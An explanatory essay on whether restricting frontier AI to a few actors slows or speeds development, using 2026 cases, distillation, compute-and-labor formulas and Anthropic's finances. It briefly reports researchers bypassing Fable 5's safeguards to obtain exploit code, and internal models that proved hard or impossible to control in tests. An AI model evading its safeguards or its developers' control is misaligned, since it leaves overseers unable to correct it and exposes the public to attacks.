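# Would restricting frontier AI to a few actors slow or speed up its development?

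## What restricted access to frontier AI means, and what has been restricted

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached, released or not. Few companies can train one, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States. These companies have mostly competed to sell each new model to as many users as possible, but there were several exceptions in 2026. In April, Anthropic kept a model from the general public because it was too good at finding ways to break into other people's software. In June, the US government took two Anthropic models off the market for nearly three weeks and had OpenAI delay the broad release of its newest model. These were all access restrictions, which are limits that a developer or government sets on who may use a model, hold its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or learn how its developer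 made it.

The people who impose such limits usually want to prevent misuse, but a single restriction can also both slow and speed up AI development. A developer that cannot sell its best model loses income it would have spent on chips and staff, and its investors may lose confidence. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the June interventions "hugely bearish". But serving customers also takes computing power that could be used for experiments. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model on June 9, 2026, it expected so much demand that it planned to drop the model from its subscription plans after two weeks and bring it back once it had the capacity. Whether a ban on sales slows or speeds up a developer's research therefore depends on how much the lost income and the freed computing power each matter, which can't be determined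 from the ban alone.

### How developers build, sell and copy a model

A language model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training is the search for good values. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, is a simple example. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes how OpenAI gathered 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages and trained the model to predict the next word from the words before it. After each round of guesses, an algorithm adjusted the model's 1.5 billion parameters toward values that would have produced better guesses. OpenAI did not train GPT-2 specifically to translate or summarize, but it learned to do a little of both from the text. GPT-2 was largely a bigger version of its predecessor, with more than ten times the parameters and data, and OpenAI expected further increases to improve performance.

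Developers still start this way, then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and earns a reward for passing tests. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, counts reinforcement learning among the techniques behind the recent rapid improvement. Alongside the large training runs, researchers do many small ones to try out data and methods. All of these runs, large and small, are capabilities research. A developer's research compute is the computing power it uses for this work rather than for serving customers.

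Once the model is finished, the developer loads the weights onto machines in data centers and charges customers for the model's answers. The price is set per token, a fragment of text roughly the length of a short word. Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens that a customer sent in and $50 per million that the model wrote. Every answer uses time on expensive chips, often the same kind the researchers want.

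The developer is a user too. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe what this can look like: employees work with versions of a model that have fewer safeguards, and an internal system may read the company's private code, write experimental code of its own and launch training runs. By the time they wrote, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the AI-written share of the company's code at about 90%, and had said that its model Claude was "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Internal use means a developer's use of its own model for its own work, whether or not outsiders can use that model as well. (Kwon and Casper's "internal deployment" is narrower and covers only systems that nobody outside the company can use.)

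Followers are developers whose best models trail the frontier and who are trying to catch up. A follower can do its own research, read what the leaders publish, and distill their models. Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The follower sends the stronger model many prompts, stores the answers, and trains its own model to answer in the same way. It needs only an account to do this, not the stronger model's weights or any trade secrets. After Anthropic found large-scale attempts to extract Claude's capabilities for competing models in authoritarian countries, it set up Fable 5 to send any request that looked like part of such an attempt to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

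### Forms of access

Outsiders can get at a model in several ways, and the ways differ mostly in how much the developer can take back afterwards.

A developer cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it. Anyone can download the trained parameters, run them on their own machines, and retrain them for a new purpose, and the developer can neither see this use nor stop it. A government could later forbid further downloads, but copies that people had already downloaded would still work.

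The public uses most frontier models through an app such as ChatGPT or a paid programming interface (an API), which lets a customer's own software send requests to the developer's machines. The developer keeps the weights and can log requests, refuse some of them, or shut off access entirely, as Anthropic did within hours in June. Public access can also be partial. Anthropic used separate AI systems, called classifiers, to detect requests to Fable 5 about cyberattacks, most requests about biology and chemistry, and suspected distillation. It sent those requests to Opus 4.8 instead, which it reported doing in fewer than 5% of sessions.

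Vetted partners use the same kind of interface, but only after the developer, and sometimes the government, has approved them. The model they get is sometimes stronger than the public one, but it can also be the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which only vetted organizations could use, was the same underlying model as the public Fable 5, but with the safeguards lifted in some areas. The same is true of their successors from later in 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, an Anthropic product page, lists scores of 74.6% for the public version and 75.3% for the restricted one on a benchmark of scientific research by AI agents. Treating the two versions as models at different levels would therefore give a badly wrong measure of how far the public trails the frontier, except in areas like hacking and virology, where the safeguards restrict what the public version can do.

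Published methods also give access, though more slowly. A developer can withhold a model but publish a paper explaining how to make it, and another competent developer with enough computers can then build its own. Access to the training code and datasets makes this faster.

The most restrictive form of access is internal use only. Nobody outside the company can send the model a prompt, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Kwon and Casper point out that internal models still affect the rest of the world, because a company's choices about them help determine what it sells later, and when.

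### Whom a restriction binds

For the pace of development, what people get matters less than who goes without. Three groups are worth keeping apart.

Customers use a model for their own work, such as checking a bank's code or drafting a hospital's letters. Restricting their access affects AI development through money and computing power, because the developer loses sales but needs less computing power to serve customers. The developer's researchers keep using the model as before.

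Some restrictions keep rivals from learning from a model or from how its developer built it. The developer can withhold the weights, leave its methods unpublished and filter against distillation. A government's ban on foreign users also restricts rivals, to the extent that those users include foreign laboratories. These restrictions affect the followers first, and they change the leader's own speed only if the leader cares how close the followers are.

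The third group is the developer's own researchers, and hardly anyone has restricted their access. Such a rule would stop a company from using its new model to build the next one, either for a fixed period or until the model passed some test. If AI does a growing share of AI research, this restriction would affect that research most directly. It is also the hardest to check from outside because, as Kwon and Casper observe, regulators have no reliable way to find out independently which internal systems exist or what they can do.

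Real measures seldom fit into only one group. A rival can be a paying customer, and a model that only vetted banks may use is also unavailable to competing laboratories. The division is still useful because calling a model "restricted" doesn't specify who can still use it. A company can withhold a model from every customer and rival while its own staff use it to build a better one.

### GPT-2, 2019

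The best-known early case is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on February 14, 2019. OpenAI withheld the model's weights, dataset and training code for fear that people would use it to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, but published a technical paper and a much smaller version with 124 million parameters. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, and wanted only to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

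In May the company named its approach staged release, which meant publishing larger and larger versions and pausing after each to see what people did with it. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August. A few outsiders had the full model before the public did. In its August update, OpenAI listed four research partners that studied misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. The Next Web, in *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019), reported that OpenAI released the complete model on November 5, nearly nine months after announcing it. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

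By August, while the full model was still withheld, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times as many as GPT-2. So the restriction affected people who wanted to use or study the full model but couldn't train one themselves. It did little to stop capable rivals and did not restrict OpenAI's own researchers. This is weak evidence about restrictions in 2026, because many groups were able to train a model like GPT-2. As early as May, OpenAI judged that many actors could already train something like the 355-million-parameter version.

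In its original announcement of GPT-2, OpenAI wrote that the techniques behind the model were so central to AI research that controlling research in this area would slow the progress of AI as a whole. OpenAI offered no measurements to support this claim. Its own policy did not test the claim either, because the company restricted the model and some details of how it was made while the research continued.

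### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic's restriction of April 7, 2026 differed from earlier ones because its model was ahead of competitors' and could already do damage. Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits, so much of this use would bring in no money for a while.

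*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, questioned the explanation. It compared the launch with that of GPT-2 and said the caution might be justified, but also that the launch had "elements of a publicity stunt". The article added that Anthropic had little to lose from holding back as long as its model outperformed the competition. If so, a voluntary restriction may last about as long as the developer's lead. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on June 2, 2026, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. The same announcement extended access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including operators of power, water and health systems.

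A week later, on June 9, the public got most of what the partners had with the launch of Fable 5, which was comparable to Mythos Preview except in the areas where its safeguards applied. The broad restriction on customers had therefore lasted nine weeks. The narrower restriction, on hacking and advanced biology, has continued in a looser form. On October 6 Anthropic opened a program with three tiers of access, to which security teams can apply. Anthropic's newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, is still available only to vetted organizations.

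### The US government's interventions, June 2026

Until June 2026, developers decided for themselves who could access their models. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that told federal agencies to set up a framework for companies to give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release (Fortune, 2026). Participation was voluntary, but the government's next step was mandatory.

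On June 12, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the US government issued Anthropic an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for all customers. The directive cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code to exploit one. Anthropic objected that weaker models already on the market could do the same, but it trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

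The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on July 1, after 19 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) gives the same timeline, based on news agency reports.

This order is the only case in the record that applied to a developer's own researchers, and it did so based on their nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a company's duties under such controls can extend to "deemed exports", where a foreign employee or contractor uses the controlled model, even indirectly through an internal tool that passes requests to it. By Anthropic's description, the order did not cover its American staff, who could keep working with the models.

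Two weeks later, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 while the administration worked out how to test new models. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. The limited preview began on June 26. Quartz (2026) put the number of partners at 20 and reported, citing a memo by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the government was approving them one by one. Partners could use the model through the programming interface and through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but it was not available in ChatGPT, according to an OpenAI help page. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the arrangement as a short-term step and argues against making it the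 long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (Axios, 2026) dates the broad release to July 9, a delay of 13 days.

The two interventions led the administration's allies to argue publicly over whether America was giving up its lead to China. We can learn almost nothing from them about how restriction affects the pace of AI development, because they were short and the request to OpenAI limited who outside the company could have GPT-5.6 without stopping OpenAI from using it.

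### The debate over keeping models inside, November 2026

By the autumn the two companies had unreleased models far stronger than anything they sold. A mathematician at Anthropic had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. On November 24 Mills, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed such models could be released safely, because the models had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

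Those two proposals would restrict different people. Under the first, customers and rivals would lose direct access indefinitely, though some of the benefit might reach them through finished products in business, science or mathematics. The developers' own researchers would keep the models and whatever help the models give them. The second would halt those researchers' main work. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said of the first proposal, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models, and that it had already delayed the start of training for one recent model to allow for more security.

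## What would count as slower or faster development

Whether restricting a frontier model slows AI development depends on whose progress one counts and what one means by "slower." Suppose Anthropic or OpenAI kept its next frontier model for internal use. Its researchers might reach the following model sooner by using the computing power that would have served customers. A follower that had planned to distill the model would fall further behind, and a hospital that had planned to buy it would see no progress from it.

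### The leader, the followers and the field

Frontier pace is the speed at which the best model anywhere improves, whether or not it is released. Follower pace is the speed at which followers improve their own best models. Field pace is harder to define, but a workable measure is how quickly developers in general become able to build a model of a given standard. When other groups replicated GPT-2 in 2019, the field advanced even though none of them moved the frontier.

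The pace at the frontier and the pace of followers can change in opposite directions because followers get part of their progress from the leader. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, estimates that China's developers are about 4 to 8 months behind America's. Yet it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms Americans discovered. On those figures, Chinese developers working without new American models would progress at a third to two thirds of the American speed.

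Excluded developers would also struggle to make up for what they lost by running more experiments, which require computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Followers also use the leader's models as tools. *My picture of the present in AI* raises the possibility that Anthropic's public models are better for engineering than OpenAI's internal ones. If so, outsiders might be getting a bigger speed-up from AI than OpenAI is. If Anthropic withdrew its public models, its rivals would lose a source of training data and a programming assistant, while Anthropic's own staff would keep both. That restriction could speed up the frontier and slow the followers. The field's pace would probably fall, since most developers are followers.

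### Delay, rate and spread

Researchers often track progress with a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Suppose a developer's best model gains 12 points a year. If a restriction stops progress for three months and the old rate then resumes, the developer ends up 3 points below where it would have been, and the gap is still 3 points five years later. If the restriction instead lowers the rate to 9 points a year, the gap is 3 points after one year but 15 after five. A measurement taken only at the end of the first year therefore couldn't distinguish a one-time delay from a lower rate.

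Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, similarly distinguishes pausing from pacing. A pause halts progress and later lets it resume, which he thinks could leave everyone worse off than before. Pacing means setting the speed of development and adjusting it to how well institutions are coping.

A restriction can also slow the spread of existing capability through the economy without affecting development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a laboratory that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. If the laboratory takes extra computing power for safety from customers, they get less service, but each new level of capability arrives on the same date. If it takes that computing power from capabilities research, each new level arrives later. The delay of GPT-5.6 in June certainly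 slowed that model's spread.

### The labor-and-compute formula

To get from a restriction to a change in pace, one needs some account of what progress is made from. The simplest one in this debate comes from Ryan Greenblatt, who set it out in an appendix to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

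The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Software progress is how fast a developer finds better algorithms, data and training methods, which reduce the computing power needed to train a model of the same capability.

Labor means the speed at which the staff work, not their number. If labor doubles, every employee thinks, writes code and gets through meetings twice as fast. Hiring twice as many people would help much less. Help from AI counts as labor to the extent that it has the same effect as speeding everyone up.

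Research compute in the formula means the computing power used for experiments, not for the final training run. Besides test runs, developers use it for synthetic data and for models they never release, according to Denain and Wu of the research group Epoch AI.

If a developer doubles its research compute while its staff work at the same speed, software progress becomes 2^0.45, or about 1.37, times as fast. Progress is less than twice as fast because the researchers still come up with ideas at the old rate. If labor doubles and research compute stays the same, software progress becomes 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. Doubling both doubles the speed, since the exponents add up to 1. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) explains that researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, and that computing power is useful only when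 researchers have ideas worth testing.

Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to software and the remaining third to larger training runs. If those runs keep growing as before, doubling research compute makes overall progress about 1.24 times as fast (two thirds of 1.37, plus one third), and doubling labor makes it about 1.31 times as fast.

The exponents are one researcher's judgment, and Greenblatt finds values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for either input. Doubling research compute would speed up software progress by 23% with an exponent of 0.3 and by 62% with an exponent of 0.7. The formula is useful for estimating the direction and rough size of a restriction's effect, but not much more.

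### What the formula leaves out

Under the formula, enough extra labor would make software progress as fast as you like, even with no additional computing power. The formula is a Cobb-Douglas function, which *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes as the intermediate case between inputs that can largely replace each other and inputs that need each other. If labor and computing power need each other more than the formula assumes, extra labor alone can speed up progress only up to a limit. A separate analysis with nearly the same title, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calculates that limit for several strengths of dependence. In one case that Epoch AI has used, software progress could never exceed about 6 times today's speed without more computing power. Other values from the economic literature put the limit anywhere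 from about 2 to 100 times today's speed.

This matters a great deal to people who expect AI to replace human researchers, but much less for ordinary access restrictions, which change the inputs by smaller amounts. With a limit of 6 and equally weighted inputs, doubling research compute makes software progress 1.38 times as fast, compared with 1.41 times under the corresponding formula without a limit.

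Greenblatt also sets diminishing returns aside, so the formula describes the pace at one moment and not over several years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a standard equation from the economics of ideas that brings them in:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the level of software, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and E is the computing power used for research. The exponent λ sets how much additional computing power helps, and the exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is positive, each further percentage gain in A takes more research than the one before, so a developer must keep increasing its research compute just to hold a steady rate of improvement.

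A one-time cut in resources eventually turns into a delay. Suppose a developer's research compute doubles every year, and a restriction halves it once before the doubling resumes. Progress slows at first, but this leaves the developer with more easy ideas than it would otherwise have had. Its rate of progress therefore recovers, and in the long run it follows its old path one year late. Its progress would slow permanently only if its resources kept growing more slowly. Similarly, a one-time gain doesn't raise the rate for good. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that researchers who speed up also use up the easy discoveries sooner, so they need ever more help from AI to keep up the new pace.

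The formula also omits three things that matter directly for access restrictions. It takes labor and computing power as given, without accounting for where the money for them comes from. It has no term for what a developer learns from its rivals or customers, although a follower may get much of its progress that way. And it treats labor and computing power as separate, even though AI assistants supply labor by running on chips that could be used for experiments.

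Estimates of software progress are themselves uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the usual statistical assumptions could change some of them by nearly a factor of ten. Much of this progress may come from better data, or from a few innovations that help more in larger training runs. If so, the distinction between software and scale is partly artificial.

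### Overhang

A slowdown might only postpone progress, creating an overhang, which is progress that developers could make quickly once the restriction ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers a limit on training compute, the computing power used to train models. It argues that rapid catch-up would happen only if the limit ended suddenly or developers found a way around it, and if they could return to where they would have been without the limit.

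AI Impacts describes two simplified models of what happens after a restriction ends. In one, an underlying curve of possible progress keeps rising during the restriction, perhaps because chips get cheaper and researchers keep having ideas, and developers jump back to it as soon as they can. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a six-month restriction leaves developers permanently six months behind. A leader that stops voluntarily can recover its lead in the first model but loses it in the second. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere between the two models but doesn't know where.

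There are good reasons to doubt a full return to the curve. Developers learn by doing, so a huge training run goes better after a run a tenth of the size. Better models also lead to further progress by bringing in revenue, investment and talented staff, and by helping with research. A developer that has missed a year of all this starts again with less. However, the equation for ideas implies that a developer that has fallen behind would gradually catch up, because it has easier discoveries ahead of it, but only if its computing power kept growing in the meantime.

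A lot of unused progress can build up under a limit on training, because researchers can keep improving their methods and save them for the next permitted run. The AI Futures Project adds that a long international agreement could leave many chips that nobody was using for capabilities research. If the agreement collapsed, those chips might make progress very fast.

Withholding a model from customers may not slow progress at the frontier at all if the developer keeps training. AI Impacts notes that developers who stop only deployment can still learn how to make more powerful models. Meanwhile, the gap grows between the models that exist and those the public can use. A release can close that gap in a day and bring public access almost back to the trend it would have followed without the restriction, because the developer has already done the work.

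How quickly followers catch up after regaining access depends on what they were missing. AI Impacts holds that overhang clearly doesn't apply to slowing the diffusion of ideas. That seems too strong for distillation, since a follower that regains access to a much better model can start copying its answers at once, and could gain within weeks some of the capabilities it had failed to develop alone.

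### Three hypothetical restrictions

If a developer closes a model to customers but keeps using it freely itself, the developer's labor is unaffected and its research compute goes up. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of a company's computing power in which 19% serves customers and 64% goes to capabilities research. Moving all of that 19% to research would give the company 30% more computing power for research. By Greenblatt's formula, software progress would then be about 12% faster, as long as experiments get their share of the increase.

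That would be a one-time gain, though, and the lost revenue could slow the growth of the company's computing power every year. Suppose its research compute would have doubled each year with sales but grows by 80% a year without them. If the company starts with 30% more research compute because of the restriction, it has more than it otherwise would have for about two and a half years, and less after that. So the same restriction can speed up the frontier at first and slow it later, while followers and customers are worse off from the first day.

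Some people who want to slow frontier development propose the reverse. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power, for example 70%, on serving outside customers. In a second breakdown by Larsen and Dean, the customers' share rises to 51% and the share for capabilities research falls to 19%. The formula gives software progress at about 58% of its earlier speed, before counting the effect of smaller training runs. On this view, serving customers slows research, at least while the company's total computing power stays the same.

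Now suppose the government closes a model to foreigners only. If the developer can check nationality, which Anthropic couldn't do quickly in June, it keeps its domestic sales and most of its researchers. It loses foreign revenue and the help of any foreign staff the rule covers. Domestic rivals can still use the model. The rule mainly affects foreign followers, who have to rely more on their own research.

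How much they slow down depends on how far they can get alone. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. By the formula, a developer with a ninth of the research compute and equally fast staff would make 37% of the software progress. This is crude, because the formula describes one developer, not a country, and because a follower still has easier ideas to find. But it is within the range implied by the AI Futures Project's catch-up estimate. The American frontier could advance at almost the same pace while China fell further behind, and someone who saw only the Chinese models would conclude that AI had slowed down.

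The last case is a model that anyone may buy but nobody may use for AI research. Revenue continues and the capability spreads, but AI researchers have to use older models. The usual proposal is a waiting period, which lifts the ban a set time after training. The AI Futures Project suggests perhaps nine months. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes starting with 10 days and possibly going up to 90. During the wait, the developer could test the model for safety. It could also keep training the model, because a ban on further training would create an overhang of unused algorithms.

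How much a delay slows development depends on how quickly AI's help is growing. If better models double the speed of a developer's staff every nine months, a nine-month wait for new models would halve the staff's speed and reduce software progress to about 68% of what it would have been. A 90-day wait would slow progress by about 12%, and a 10-day wait by between 1% and 2%. If new models were hardly more useful to researchers than old ones, even a nine-month wait would make little difference. It would make some difference now. According to Cotra's account of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's capabilities have been improving about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI.

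The loss also compounds, because slower progress delays the next research assistant too. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) therefore expect a cap on research compute to slow development immediately and a waiting period to slow it more in the long term. They would combine the two if politics allowed.

They also distinguish waiting periods that cover only a developer's internal use from uniform ones that also cover outside users. If the rule bound only the developer that trained the model, rivals could buy the model and use it for their own AI research while the developer waited. The leader would slow down and its followers would speed up, the opposite of what happens when a developer keeps its best model to itself.

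## Do customers fund research or compete with it for computing power?

A developer that stops selling its best model frees up computing power but loses income. Some people expect the lost income to matter more. Their funding argument is that a restriction reduces sales, so the developer and its investors spend less on chips and staff, which slows research. The crowding-out argument is that customers use some of the developer's existing chips while its researchers want more than they can get, so serving fewer customers would free chips for experiments.

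A restriction could both reduce the customer revenue that funds research and free computing power for it, so the disagreement is about how large each effect is and how soon it arrives. Anthropic made this easier to judge by publishing its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public, on October 26, 2026, and adding its third-quarter results a week later.

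### Would a restriction cut sales?

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025 and $11.6 billion in the spring quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A total ban on sales would badly hurt the company, but the restrictions of 2026 mostly covered a developer's newest model and left the older ones on sale.

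Keeping a frontier model from the public can cost its developer little revenue. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April and May, and sold Fable 5 for only three days in June before the government ordered it off the market. Even so, Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter over the previous quarter. Growth fell to 47% in the third quarter, with Fable 5 back on sale from July 1.

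Withholding a model surely doesn't raise sales, but other things explain the slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points to customers' dislike of several Claude Opus models and to a strong competing model from OpenAI. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts also cost Anthropic about $600 million between the two quarters. This suggests that customers compare a developer's public models with its rivals' public models, and care much less about the models it withholds. A restriction on one developer would then start to hurt its sales when a rival's public model overtook its own. The money would go to the rival, so the industry might have about as much to invest as before. If a restriction held every developer to the same level, customers would have no better model to switch to, but sales that depend on more capable models would be delayed.

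Customers who fall back on an older model still use chips. A ban on selling only the newest model therefore frees less computing power and costs less revenue than a ban on all sales.

### Could a few partners pay for everyone?

A developer might try to make up for lost customers by charging the remaining ones more. By June, Project Glasswing had about 200 partner organizations, and each would have to pay about $340 million a year to replace a total of $17 billion a quarter. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 11,900 business customers who each brought in more than $100,000 a year. A few banks and technology companies might pay hundreds of millions for a model that their competitors couldn't get. Anthropic also wanted to reach hospitals and the maintainers of free software, but they couldn't pay that much.

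There is some evidence that a milder version would work. Demirer and colleagues, whom Gan cites, estimated in 2025 that the short-run price elasticity of demand for language-model tokens is just above one, so a 10% higher price reduces use by a little over 10% and revenue hardly changes. With an elasticity of 1.1, a developer that halved the volume it sold would free half the chips serving customers, and could charge 88% more and lose only about 6% of its revenue.

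That calculation probably makes restriction look better than it is. The estimates describe short-run responses, and customers respond more strongly when they have time to change suppliers or rewrite their software. A single developer that raises prices also loses customers to rivals, which doesn't happen when the whole market raises prices. And under a safety restriction, customers get access because they are trustworthy or defend something important, which has little to do with how much they would pay.

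### Would investors wait for later returns?

For years, sales of the most capable models had little effect on the pace of AI development. Chips got cheaper mainly because of the wider semiconductor industry and investment related to video games. Google could treat its laboratory DeepMind as a long-term investment that also produced useful narrower systems, such as speech synthesis. If research were still funded this way, the argument that restriction slows AI by cutting revenue would fail, because investors would keep paying whether or not anyone could buy the model.

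Anthropic does have a lot of investors' money left. Mowshowitz puts the total raised at $141 billion, with $131 billion still on hand. In the first half of 2026 its business brought in about $3.45 billion more cash than it spent, even after capital spending, so it didn't need to draw on investors' money. By the end of September it had $146.6 billion available, including a credit line. Its operating expenses for the third quarter were $17.5 billion, and at that rate it could go without any revenue for about two years.

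But spending was rising fast. Operating expenses had been $10.6 billion in the previous quarter, and if they kept growing by 65% a quarter, the same money would last less than nine months. A developer with no sales could therefore continue its research at the same level for a good while, but could keep expanding it only briefly.

Beyond that, the developer would need new money from investors. Mowshowitz thinks the core of Anthropic's business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. An investor who believes in such a plan might accept years without sales, especially if the developer could show that its internal models had achieved something like a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

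Epoch AI gives a reason to doubt that many investors would go along. Returns on very large AI investments are uncertain, so investors prefer to fund one expansion, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to fund the next. Stopping after a tenfold expansion would cost much less than finding out after a thousandfold one that the money was wasted. A restriction on sales takes away the information investors need for the next decision. Epoch AI acknowledges that better benchmarks might provide this information instead, and revenue from a few partners would also provide some evidence.

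Epoch AI expected this caution to slow the growth of computing power soon, but it hasn't yet done so at Anthropic. Gan notes that the company's spending on computing power doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026. Sales were growing even faster, so investors who waited for returns before paying for more computing power would have seen large ones. When Anthropic (2026) announced a large chip agreement with Google and Broadcom in April, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, cited both the exponential growth of the customer base and the aim of staying at the frontier as reasons for it.

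Lenders have a more direct interest in sales than shareholders do. In one arrangement that Epoch AI describes, a company created for the deal borrows money to buy racks of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt, and the lenders can take the racks if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom guarantees most of the debt, which lowered the interest rate. Lenders like these don't share in the profits if AI improves AI. They care whether Anthropic can make its lease payments, so a ban on sales would make them charge more or lend less.

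### How soon would less money mean fewer chips?

Most of the computing power researchers will use next year is already under contract. As of early November, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. That is more than 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Tully counts $630 billion in seven of these contracts and reports that 70% of it is non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay for that capacity even if it doesn't use it.

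In the short run, such contracts protect research from a loss of sales, because the chips arrive anyway, but in the long run they make the loss more damaging. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while the company must still pay its bills. All the cash and credit it had in September would cover only a third of the bills it cannot cancel.

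Some of the computing power could also disappear quickly. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). At the full rate, the agreement costs $3.75 billion a quarter. Anthropic's whole bill for computing power in the second quarter was $5.6 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic also buys capacity on short-term commitments that cost significantly more than its long-term deals, and it blamed these commitments for most of its third-quarter operating loss. A developer short of money would presumably give up such capacity first.

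The more computing capacity a developer wants, the longer it takes to build. Epoch AI estimates that a company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, build a data center in one to two years, and get a new chip factory built in four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year. If a restriction led investors to cancel a data center today, researchers wouldn't miss it until about 2028.

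Eventually, their computing power would grow more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* derives a rule that if the computing power used for research and training grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. The evaluation group METR measures that length as how long humans take to do the software tasks that a model completes half of the time. It doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, so under the rule it would double about every 14 months if computing power grew half as fast.

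In the paper's derivation, models get better through larger training runs and better algorithms, and in the long run algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth of the computing power used for experiments. If computing power for both training and experiments grows half as fast, both sources of progress slow by half. The paper applies this rule to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 rather than 2029.

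This rule depends on strong assumptions. One is that only computing power limits research on algorithms, so AI researchers could never speed up progress without more chips. Another is that experiments and training runs keep the same shares of total computing power. As a check, the paper compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and finds roughly the expected pattern, though it doesn't present this as decisive.

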